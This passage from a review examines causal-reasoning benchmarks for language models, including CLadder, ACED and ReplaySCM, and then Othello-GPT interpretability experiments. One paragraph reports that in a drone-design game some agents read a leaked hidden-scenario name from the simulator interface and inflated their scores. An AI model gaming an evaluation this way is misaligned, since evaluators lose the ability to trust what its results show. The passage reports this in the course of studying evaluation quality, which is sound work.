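On CLadder questions that already used nonsense words, renaming made no difference on average. Yu and Zhou conclude that the reported accuracies reflect "memorized lexical priors" more than causal inference. The differences between topics suggest that familiar words influenced the models' answers, but the argument that this influence outweighed causal inference is weaker.

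The result on nonsense words is a weak control, because renaming can't lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. One of the five small models answered "no" to every nonsense question about interventions, another answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three scored near chance. The same problem weakens Yu and Zhou's argument that renaming doesn't make questions harder in general. They point out that accuracy on questions about association didn't fall, but it was only 50.8% before the renaming.

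Renaming probably also changed some of the problems themselves. Yu and Zhou write that the causal graph is still present after renaming, but the examples they print never state it. If the models saw the questions in that form, replacing the names removed an important clue to the graph, which the calculation needs. In one garbled example, freckles become X3 in the data but X2 in the question, so the question no longer asks about the recorded outcome.

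Replacing the nouns in CRASS and e-CARE questions unavoidably removes information needed to answer them. Suppose a man dropped a glass on a stone floor, and the question is what would have happened if he had dropped it on a pillow. With every noun replaced, an X1 dropped an X2 on an X3, and the question is what would have happened with an X4, which no reasoner could know. The 29.6-point drop on CRASS therefore shows mainly that its questions require common-sense knowledge. It is not evidence that models lack causal reasoning, since people who understand causes would lose points too.

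Finally, the models had to answer immediately. For CLadder, Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities a small model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, and they told the larger models to output only the answer. Few people could do the division in the cholesterol question without working it out. Prompts that asked the small models to reason in steps narrowed the gap, but mostly because accuracy on the original questions fell. With one of these prompts, the five small models gave no usable answer in 48% of cases on average.

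One exception was the 14-billion-parameter model, which got 72.2% of the renamed intervention questions right after seeing five worked examples. Without examples, it got only 64.0% right even with the original names, so it was capable of more than its answers without examples had shown. DeepSeek-R1's smaller drops suggest something similar, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no valid answer. Yu and Zhou limit their claim to models answering without examples or further training, and they did not test the strongest closed models.

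### Patterns in the questions

Those closed models now score far higher on CLadder. In October 2026, Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested a series of OpenAI models (*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*). GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly when it could reason first and 81.4% when it could not. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% and 84.4%. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the original CLadder questions that use nonsense words and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense. Its accuracy was high enough for a drop to show, unlike that of the small models in Caliper, so familiar facts such as "smoking causes cancer" cannot explain its score.

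Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. They attribute the scores to patterns that CLadder's generator leaves in its questions, which models have learned from the many public copies of the data. For example, many questions about the average effect of an intervention begin with two probabilities. A model can almost always answer these correctly by comparing the two and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the question supplies up to seven probabilities. The cholesterol question is one of the exceptions.

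To measure how well such patterns can predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, a few of the probabilities and whether certain phrases appeared. It was not given the causal graph itself, yet it answered 86.8% of the questions correctly. They also trained four open language models on public CLadder questions. The models' accuracy started between 52% and 64%, and after 16,000 examples all four exceeded 94%.

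The researchers then deleted the background, the causal graph or both, which lowered five frontier models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities should have made the questions unanswerable, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small wording changes sometimes had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost always got it wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right only 8% of the time.

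These tests show that CLadder is a leaky benchmark, but a model that reasons well can also do without redundant information. A student who sees the four percentages in the cholesterol question can guess that drug assignment is an instrument, because an exam would be unlikely to give those numbers for any other purpose. According to Clarke and colleagues, knowing a question's story is often enough to predict the answer. A model that guesses sensibly would therefore beat 50% without the numbers, and it might still calculate the answer when given them.

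The results for individual question types also fit the explanation badly in places. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactuals with deterministic rules | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
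| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

For collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one variable affects another or does *not* affect it. This is the easiest pattern in the benchmark. A model that had thoroughly learned the benchmark's patterns should get every such question right, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed three in ten. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both reasoning models got more than nine in ten right. The simplest explanation is that the reasoning models worked the answers out, and the gain from letting them reason supports this. However, a large language model might have learned subtler patterns than the random forest could use.

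Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while a random forest reached 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems. That may be true, but GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, which suggests that something other than ability determined the scores. The prompt required a one-word answer, and the models may have interpreted the questions differently than their writers intended.

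### Flipped answers, raw data and stories

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, February 2026) makes surface patterns less useful by including questions on which relying on them leads to the wrong answer. It contains pairs of similar questions about the same three events. For example, an increase in umbrella sales doesn't cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, but the monsoon season does cause both. One question from each pair is in the training set, and the other, which has the opposite answer, is in the test set. Other pairs reverse which type of question has the answer "yes", so that a model can't just learn the template.

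The researchers tested only one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. On the confounder questions, it scored 52.9% before training and 52.4% after training on answers alone. Training on written reasoning steps as well raised this to 89.2%. The corresponding gains were smaller for chains (61.2% to 69.0%) and colliders (62.9% to 85.6%). A variant that gradually stopped training the model on the early steps did about as well or better. When the researchers added irrelevant text before the reasoning steps in training, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with full reasoning training and 9 points with the variant.

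Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of answer-only training to reliance on similar wording. However, a model that copied the answer from the matching training question would have scored close to zero. The actual score of 52% shows that the model hadn't learned the task, but not that the paired wording misled it. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because the training text gave the model a fixed explanation for each causal structure. The model still had to decide which structure applied to umbrellas and monsoons, but it could do that from general knowledge.

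All the questions so far come with the relevant facts summarised. CausalPitfalls, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, instead gives models datasets with more than 500 cases each. In one challenge, a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. The easiest version of the question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the drug affects recovery. A language model grades the answers against a detailed rubric, and its marks were close to those that three statistics PhD students gave on a sample of 150 answers.

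In these 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 earned 25.2% of the available points when it answered from the raw data alone, and 37.3% when it could write and run code. On confounding and selection bias, its score rose from 17.3% to 47.1%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, improved only from 40.7% to 43.0% overall. Some small models did worse with code because they wrote faulty programs, and Mistral 7B fell from 14.4% to 7.7%. The scores with code are more informative about causal understanding, because without code a model has to calculate regressions on hundreds of rows unaided.

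Hints made more difference than code. Without code, o4-mini scored 60.7% on the easiest versions and 17.8% on the hardest. With code, its score still fell from 56.7% to 32.8%. It could often correct for a confounder that someone had named, but it recognised the need much less often without prompting. Recognising the problem is the more important skill for a model that advises on policy or medicine.

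The same researchers tested whether names can override evidence. They labelled a drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and supplied data in which it was either good or bad for health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the label in every case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial whatever the label or the data. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases. This test shows the influence of names better than removing every noun does, because the data always contained the information needed for the right answer. But the test had only four cases, and all three models are now old.

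Models are better at finding causes stated in a text than at applying them. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice questions for each of 4,145 passages. The first is about a cause or effect in the passage, the second about what would follow from a new action, and the third about what would have happened if an earlier event had been different. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5%, 81.9% and 73.1% on the three types of question without examples in the prompt. People scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%. Adding examples raised Gemini's score on the third type to 77.5%, still well below the human score.

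Li and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model could answer from memory by keeping a pair of events only if three advanced models, without seeing the passage, agreed that neither caused the other. They also classified the wrong answers. On the first level, Gemini 3 Flash's most common error was picking a true but irrelevant detail from the passage. On counterfactuals, half of its errors were statements that the passage didn't support. For instance, if a passage explains that a procedure restores blood flow to the heart but doesn't say how much it reduces mortality, an answer claiming a 50% reduction is unsupported.

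The human comparison makes METER's result more convincing than a low score alone would be. But its three levels differ slightly from Pearl's, since finding a stated cause is reading comprehension and Pearl's first level concerns only correlation. Scores may drop across the levels partly because models fail to stay within the passage as strictly as the questions require, which is a different skill from working out a counterfactual.

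Answers to open questions about history or technology are even harder to grade strictly. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) collects 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Half the score comes from a rubric of mechanisms and consequences that a good answer should mention. For the other half, GPT-5.4 turns the answer into a graph of causal claims and checks whether the text supports each link.

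In this scheme, a link counts as supported if the answer clearly expresses it, whether or not it is true. An unsupported link could therefore come from the grader misreading the answer, and a well-written but false explanation could score well. The main results include no human answers, so it is unclear how far 64.6 is from a good score. The grader is also closely related to the winning model.

Researchers can check whether a model is consistent without deciding what the right answer is. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, answer it again with one change, and then answer it with the change undone. The last answer should match the first. On school mathematics, most of the small open models they tested were correct more often than consistent. On questions about short computer programs, the reverse was generally true. Consistency alone is a weak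 test, though, because a model can copy its first answer or make the same mistake twice.

### What a high or a low score supports

A high score is evidence of causal reasoning only to the extent that easier methods would fail. On CLadder's questions about average effects, a random forest got 96.8%, so GPT-5.5's 99.6% is very little evidence. Its 94.0% on deterministic counterfactuals is stronger evidence, because the random forest did no better than guessing on those. Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simple trained model, or keeping both the question generator and its questions private. Even then, a high score would show only that a model can solve that kind of problem in that form. A model that correctly calculates the effect of an instrument may still fail to notice a confounder in a spreadsheet.

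A low score is evidence of a limit only if the question contains enough information to answer it and the model had a fair chance to use that information. Caliper's common-sense questions don't contain enough information, and its one-word answers don't give models a fair chance to use what they have. Those results are still relevant to products that use a model's immediate answers. METER's counterfactual questions come closer to meeting both conditions, since people answered 91% of them correctly from the same passages. Low scores on them are reasonable evidence that the models of early 2026 had a real weakness, although newer models may not share it.

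In every test described here, someone else had already chosen the variables and collected the evidence for the model. In ACED, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the questions it was given but repaired almost no broken systems, which suggests that this help makes a large difference.

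## Finding causes by experiment

Anyone who understands the question "does more irrigation raise the yield?" knows to irrigate some plants more than others and compare the yields. Somebody who knows only that a greenhouse's yield has fallen must first decide what to test. If the greenhouse has 25 controls and each can go up or down, there are 50 ways to change one control and 1,200 ways to change two, before considering how much to change each control. Fifteen experiments would leave most of these combinations untried.

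In ACED's repair tasks, Chen and colleagues gave the controls realistic names, units and ranges but assigned their causal roles at random, so irrigation may cause the problem in one world and do nothing in another. This addresses the main worry about the text benchmarks, because a model can't find the cause by remembering what irrigation usually does. It also makes the tasks less realistic, since a real agronomist would rightly start from what she knows about plants. The scores therefore measure how well a model finds causes by experiment alone, and may understate how useful it would be in a greenhouse where its prior knowledge applies.

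### Repairing a broken system

The failing systems come from ten domains, such as battery manufacturing and water treatment. The agent sees only a reported outcome, which usually tracks the system's true performance. Some controls, called levers, act on the hidden cause of the loss, while others relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. On each turn the agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, analyse its data in Python, or submit an answer.

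The answer has two parts. The first is a recommended fix, which the researchers run on the hidden model. If U is the average true performance, the fix recovers this share of the possible improvement:

B = (U(recommended fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change))

A harmful fix scores 0, and B must reach 0.9 to pass. The second part is a causal account, in which the agent names a signal that marks the hidden cause, lists the decoys (signals that correlate with the outcome only through a confounder), and states whether each lever raises or lowers performance. The account passes if its average score across these three items is at least 0.8. In a world with one lever and two decoys, an account that misses one decoy but is otherwise correct scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and passes. An account that names the wrong signal for the hidden cause scores at most 0.67 and fails.

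In one greenhouse world, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. The low setting locks up a micronutrient and damages the leaves, so dead leaf tissue is the marker. Soil moisture and canopy temperature are decoys, which correlate with yield only because they and yield all depend on when the crop was planted. Three treatments reduce the leaf damage without removing its cause. Setting irrigation to 25.6 raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, and a fix must recover roughly 315 of those 350 grams to pass.

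Correlations are more misleading in a type of world called a confounded reversal. Suppose half the bays in a greenhouse are damp, and damp lowers a bay's yield from 100 to 70. Running a bay's dehumidifier on high instead of low adds 10 to its yield, whether the bay is damp or dry. Staff use high in 80% of damp bays and 20% of dry ones, but the records don't mention damp. Bays on high average 100 − 0.8 × 30 + 10 = 86, and bays on low average 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 94. An agent that trusted this correlation would switch every bay to low, lowering the average yield from 90 to 85.

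The agent can discover the mistake by setting one random batch of bays to low and another to high. Half of each batch is then damp, and the average yield is 85 on low and 95 on high. The fix is to turn the dehumidifiers up, though the agent may have to try several settings before it recovers enough of the lost yield. In its account, the agent must also give the effect the opposite sign to the correlation. A person who knows what dehumidifiers do might guess all this without a test, but in ACED any control could have this role, so the agent has to try both directions.

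The table shows the percentage of the time that three models found a working fix for each of the nine structures. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 540 worlds, and those for the GPT models come from three runs on a subset of 54.

| Structure | What makes it hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A mere correlate looks like a cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
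| Selection | The passive records are a filtered sample | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | A control improves only the reported outcome | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too little and too much both fail | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly together | 3 | 61 | 50 |
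| Competing causes | Two independent causes each need a fix | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

None of the twelve models repaired more than 6% of the worlds in either of the last two rows. For Astra, 6% means one success in 18 attempts. Hidden-subtype worlds also contain a second cause, which makes them even harder. Opus wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups three times but left out the other fix each time.

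Counting only worlds where both the fix and the account passed, Astra's overall pass rate was 43%, Sol's was 32% and Opus's was 17%. The gaps are less precise than they look, because Sol's three runs on the same worlds gave 43%, 22% and 31%. When Chen and colleagues posed a specific question or decision, Opus got 94% right with its best software. These tasks were not trivial, and included choosing a treatment that helps patients without harming a protected group. But the correct answer was "none" for seven of the ten questions that asked for a list of causes or effects, which favors a model that is cautious about naming any.

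The two kinds of task differ in their worlds as well as in who chooses the question. The posed questions are about worlds with no hidden variables, while the repair worlds have hidden causes, misleading outcomes and doses to tune. Difficulty in choosing experiments therefore can't explain the whole gap between 94% and 17%.

### Where the investigations stop

Because every experiment runs on a known model, Chen and colleagues could check whether each set of controls an agent tried would have passed as a fix. They recorded how often agents reached five milestones. The table gives percentages from each model's first run.

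| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All twelve models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always tested a relevant control in the right direction, but then often failed to find the dose or the second control needed to complete the repair. Opus more often failed earlier. In many worlds it never tested any relevant control by itself, and in others it tested relevant controls only in the direction that made things worse. One would expect the second mistake from an agent that chooses which way to move a control based on a confounded correlation.

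In ACED, agents recommended a working fix in 95% of the cases where they had run one. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models discarded successes more often in a game where they design drones. The models see damage only on drones that survive. In some scenarios a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so the survivors tend to have broken antennas, and strengthening the antenna is a mistake. In about 10% of sessions on these scenarios, the model found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. The difference from ACED may be due to the game's noisy data and small test batches, which can make a good design look bad by chance.

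*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing experiments from interpreting their results more cleanly than ACED does. Models had to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. This requires controlled experiments, which change one variable while holding the others fixed. If heat causes drownings only by bringing more swimmers, for example, changing the heat will change the number of drownings unless the experiment holds the number of swimmers fixed.

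Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds when the researchers supplied suitable controlled experiments, and in 9 when the experiments they supplied left the other variables free. In another test, they gave it the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect, and it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

From a much larger set of runs, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of errors to the design of experiments. That figure depends on ignoring the passive records that agents also collected. Every variable is visible in these worlds, so a suitable regression on passive data can also identify the direct causes. When the researchers ran such regressions themselves and counted the results as available evidence, the share of errors they could blame on missing evidence fell from 94.0% to 31.3%. In most of the remaining cases, the agent had enough data for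 the right answer but never did the analysis. Counting these regressions credits agents with work they didn't do, so 31.3% is a lower bound, but 94.4% clearly overstates how many errors came from the choice of experiments. Most of the errors also came from a single model, Sonnet 4.6.

At least some of this failure is easy to correct. Given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task and found the exact causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. Astra ran such experiments without being told to and got all fifteen worlds right. So a model may understand what a controlled experiment is and still not think to run one. When an agent works unsupervised, this has the same practical effect as not understanding controlled experiments at all.

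### A working fix with the wrong explanation

Only 55% of the working fixes that agents recommended in ACED came with a correct causal account. In the other cases, the agent named the wrong marker, listed the wrong decoys or gave a lever the wrong sign. The Claude models had the largest gap between finding a working fix and explaining it correctly, and Opus correctly explained fewer than half of its working fixes.

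In principle, a successful repair provides much of the missing information. Repairing the cause should change the marker but not the decoys, so an agent could compare the signals before and after the repair. However, once the agent has found a fix, it may have few experiments left and may put less effort into the explanation.

A model can also predict well without learning the right mechanism. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models studied invented crystals and predicted the resonance frequency of a new one. In worlds with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time using only passive records, but the arrows in its causal graph scored only 0.47 on F1, where 1 is perfect. When it combined records with its own experiments, its graph score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%. Predicting the frequency requires only the rule for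 frequency, so a model can do it well while being wrong about how the other properties affect one another.

The missing knowledge matters once conditions change. Yang and colleagues added a hidden disturbance to some worlds. The smaller GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as before when the disturbance affected only properties other than the frequency (40–54%, compared with 48%), but its accuracy fell to 26–40% when the disturbance could affect the frequency. In the drone game, among designs that had done well in small test batches, those from sessions with good causal explanations survived 3 percentage points more often in the final test, while the others survived 4.5 points less often. This is weak evidence that understanding the mechanism made the designs more reliable, because very few sessions had good explanations and language models graded the explanations.

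An agent can also get a good outcome without experimenting. During early runs of the drone game, the simulator's interface exposed the name of the hidden scenario, and some agents read it. The leak raised drone survival on those trials by an average of 18.5 points, and the researchers later removed it. An evaluator who looked only at the survival rate would have concluded that those agents had worked out the scenario themselves.

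### Writing down the mechanism

*ReplaySCM*, from May 2026, gives the model tables of results from interventions instead of letting it choose experiments. The interventions are on a world in which every variable is either true or false, and the model must write a logical rule for each variable that has causes in that world. A program then runs the rules under the interventions the model saw and under new ones, and compares the output with the correct results.

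Suppose R has no causes and Y is always the opposite of R. The tables contain one row where R is 0 and Y is 1, and another where an intervention sets R to 1 and Y becomes 0. The rule "Y = not R" reproduces both rows, and "Y = R" reproduces neither. Any formula that gives the right results counts as correct, even if the model writes it in an unusual way.

The main difficulty is that one wrong rule can make the whole causal model wrong. When the order of the variables was hidden, GPT-5.4, the strongest language model in this setting, found most of the causal arrows (an F1 of 0.89) but identified every variable's causes correctly in only 28% of its submissions. In 63% of problems, its rules reproduced the results of every intervention it had seen, and in 29% they also reproduced the results of every new one. Two conventional search programs scored 54% and 62% by the same standard.

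Some of those failures occurred because the evidence was incomplete. The better of the two programs fitted the original tables in 99.6% of problems but failed on new interventions in more than a third, so several sets of rules must often have fitted the tables. In another version of the test, the researcher added evidence until extensive searches found no other set of rules that fitted it. Every submission that fitted all the evidence then predicted the new interventions correctly. Models still did worse when the order was hidden, which shows that they had trouble finding a causal model that fitted the data even when there was enough evidence to identify one.

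Given a valid causal model, Gemini 3.1 Pro could produce a different one that also fitted the evidence, and name an experiment that would tell the two apart, in 95% of cases. When it had to start from scratch, it fitted the evidence in only 11% of the matching problems. Starting from a valid causal model made the task considerably easier, because Gemini usually made only small edits to it. Even so, these AI models seem well able to choose an experiment that separates two stated hypotheses, though coming up with the hypotheses is harder.

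### Causal reasoning, search, memory or statistics

A simple procedure without a language model did almost as well as the best agent at repairing ACED's worlds. It takes one batch of passive measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, and tests the top three in both directions. It then searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. With the same limit of 15 experiments, it fixed 51% of the worlds in the smaller set, compared with 53% for Astra. On all 540 worlds, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus.

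The procedure works because it uses correlation only to choose which variables to test. Confounding can reverse the sign of the correlation between a dehumidifier's setting and yield, but the correlation still identifies the dehumidifier as worth testing, and trying both directions shows which one helps. The procedure never builds a causal graph. It gives a poor account of the mechanism, and it fixed no world with competing causes or a hidden subtype. Disciplined testing can therefore achieve a fix rate of about 50% with very little causal understanding, so an agent that scores below 50% may lack only disciplined testing.

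The comparison somewhat favours the procedure, which keeps all its data. The agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, unless they used code to reanalyse stored data. When they could see the full conversation, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, rose from 4% to 19%. Opus's rate of finding working fixes rose by 13 percentage points, but it explained hardly any more of its worlds correctly. Sol's acceptance rate didn't change. Some models' low scores are therefore partly due to the test's limits on memory.

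Other results suggest that models search poorly. Opus's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% when it had 30 experiments instead of 15, whereas agents in *CausaLab* left about half their experiments unused even when they failed. Their final hypotheses often contradicted data they had already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy in four-variable worlds from 48% to 60%. Stopping after the first plausible explanation could also account for many of the failures on competing causes, though nobody has run the same check in those cases.

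Conventional methods also recover whole causal graphs better than language models do. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) combined the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions. This combination had an F1 score of 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Random graphs scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. The models had only 10 to 25 samples per intervention, and a person reading such noisy tables by eye might not do much better. But giving the models statistical tools didn't raise their scores. It mostly led them to run more tests and fewer interventions.

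Chen and colleagues write that it would take further controlled experiments to tell whether failures come from causal reasoning, statistical inference or search, but the milestones make some explanations more likely than others. Astra and Sol usually identified the control that mattered and which way to turn it, so their failed repairs look mostly like failures of search. Opus tested in the wrong direction and gave poor explanations, which looks more like causal error, especially since a fuller memory helped it find fixes but not explain them. *ReplaySCM* has no noise, no long history to remember and no experiments to choose, so those can't explain the models' low scores. But fitting a set of rules to the tables is itself a large search, and the models had to do it without tools.

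## Internal states that drive the output: Othello-GPT

Researchers can rarely tell from test scores how a model reached its answer, so some look inside the network. Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on, because a researcher can overwrite some of the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input), let the rest of the computation run, and see how the output changes. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, with the network as the causal system.

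If the output changes in the expected way, the internal state causes the output. A separate claim is that the model represents real-world causes, meaning that it contains the information needed to work out what an intervention in the world would do. Papers use "causal" for both claims. Only the first is true of the hypothetical network that estimated heat from ice cream sales.

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello-GPT.

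### Training on lists of moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board with rows A to H and columns 1 to 8. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between black discs on C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then reply with C4, C6 or E6. Working out these legal replies requires knowing the current color of each disc, which can change many times during a game.

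Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares was represented by an arbitrary symbol. The network received no board, colours or rules, and no information about which squares are adjacent, such as C4 and C5. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal but not how to play well. The researchers trained another copy on games from human championships.

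On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For the version trained on championship games, the rate was 5.17%. To check that the network hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%. But the network could have achieved these low error rates either by keeping track of the board or by learning many statistical patterns among the symbols.

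### Reading the board from the activations

To look for an internal board, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property of the world from a network's activations. They trained one probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly, with error rates of at least 20.4%. Nonlinear probes, whose extra layer let them combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer.

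A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it might have computed the board from traces of the moves. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2% on the seventh layer of an untrained network, so it could not do this from just any encoding of the moves. However, training might have made the moves easier to decode without the network ever using a representation of the board. Even an accurate probe only shows that the activations correlate with the board.

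### Changing one disc

To test whether the network used the internal board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probes decoded a board with one disc changed. They did not change the input moves or the network's weights. If the internal board drives the predictions, the network should now predict moves that are legal on the edited board, even though the input moves lead to a different one.

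Take the position after Black opens with C5. Black has C5, D4, D5 and E5, White has only E4, and it is White's turn. Now suppose an edit changes D5 to white:

- C4 and E6 remain legal, because each still traps a black disc against E4.
- C6 becomes illegal, because the disc it would have trapped, on D5, is now white.
- B5, D3 and F5 become legal, because each traps a black disc against D5.

No legal game reaches this board. Five discs mean that Black has made one move, and opening with C5 always turns D5 black.

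To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board and took that many of the network's top predictions, which is five in the example. If these were B5, C4, C6, E6 and F5, there would be two errors: C6, which is illegal, and D3, which is legal but missing.

The edits used gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to reduce an error:

x' = x − α × ∂L/∂x

Here x is the vector of activations, L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably using information about the moves that was left intact by the edit. Li and colleagues got the best results by editing the activations after the fourth layer and every later layer.

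On 1,000 boards reachable by legal play, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. On 1,000 unreachable boards, it made an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The results on unreachable boards are especially good evidence that the network uses an internal board, because no training game contained those boards and so the network cannot have memorised which moves follow.

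### Mine, yours and empty

The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled the discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for linear probes that used the black and white labels.

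The network encodes a black disc differently every turn. If no player has missed a turn, Black moves on odd turns, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. A nonlinear probe can express this combination of conditions, which a weighted sum can't.

With a linear code, editing the board takes a single addition at each layer:

x' = x + αp

The vector p is the probe's direction for the desired label, and α is the strength of the edit. If p has length 1, the edit raises the probe's score for that label by α. In the example above, White is about to move and D5 is black, so the network should represent the disc as "yours". Adding the direction for "D5 is mine" is meant to change the disc to white. The network should then stop predicting C6 as a move for White and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. Adding the direction for "D5 is empty" would remove the disc instead.

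Nanda and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one. The table shows the average number of errors.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler edit worked at least as well, which makes it much less likely that the probe had computed the board, because taking a weighted sum is not enough to follow a game of Othello from a list of moves. Nevertheless, Nanda wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the finding only "(slightly)" strengthens the evidence that such networks can learn a model of the world.

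The internal board only partly determines the predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the network can use shortcuts that don't require the full board. But editing the internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit.

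The linear code also has some internal structure. Three labels for each of 64 squares make 192 directions, which could be unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that one vector for each square and one for each label are enough to reconstruct the board with 99% accuracy. The network therefore seems to use much the same code for "mine" on every square. Edits based on this structure produced almost no errors, even when they changed several discs at once. However, the researchers tried every combination of ten edit strengths on each test position, so the result is stronger evidence that a suitable edit exists than that any fixed edit is reliable.

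### The board and the rules

Knowing where the discs are is different from knowing what a move would do to them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), who worked on Othello-GPT, make this distinction in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They propose that a network has a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can read a simplified state of the world from its activations. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same state from the raw input. They do not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions, which they leave to future work. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a world model normally includes the effects of actions.

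Othello-GPT must have learned something about the effects of moves, or its internal board would soon be out of date. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped. When they edited the activations to undo one of these flips, the predictions mostly matched the resulting board, with an average of 0.49 errors versus 1.69 without the edit. The network therefore represents part of a move's effect and uses that representation to predict what comes next.

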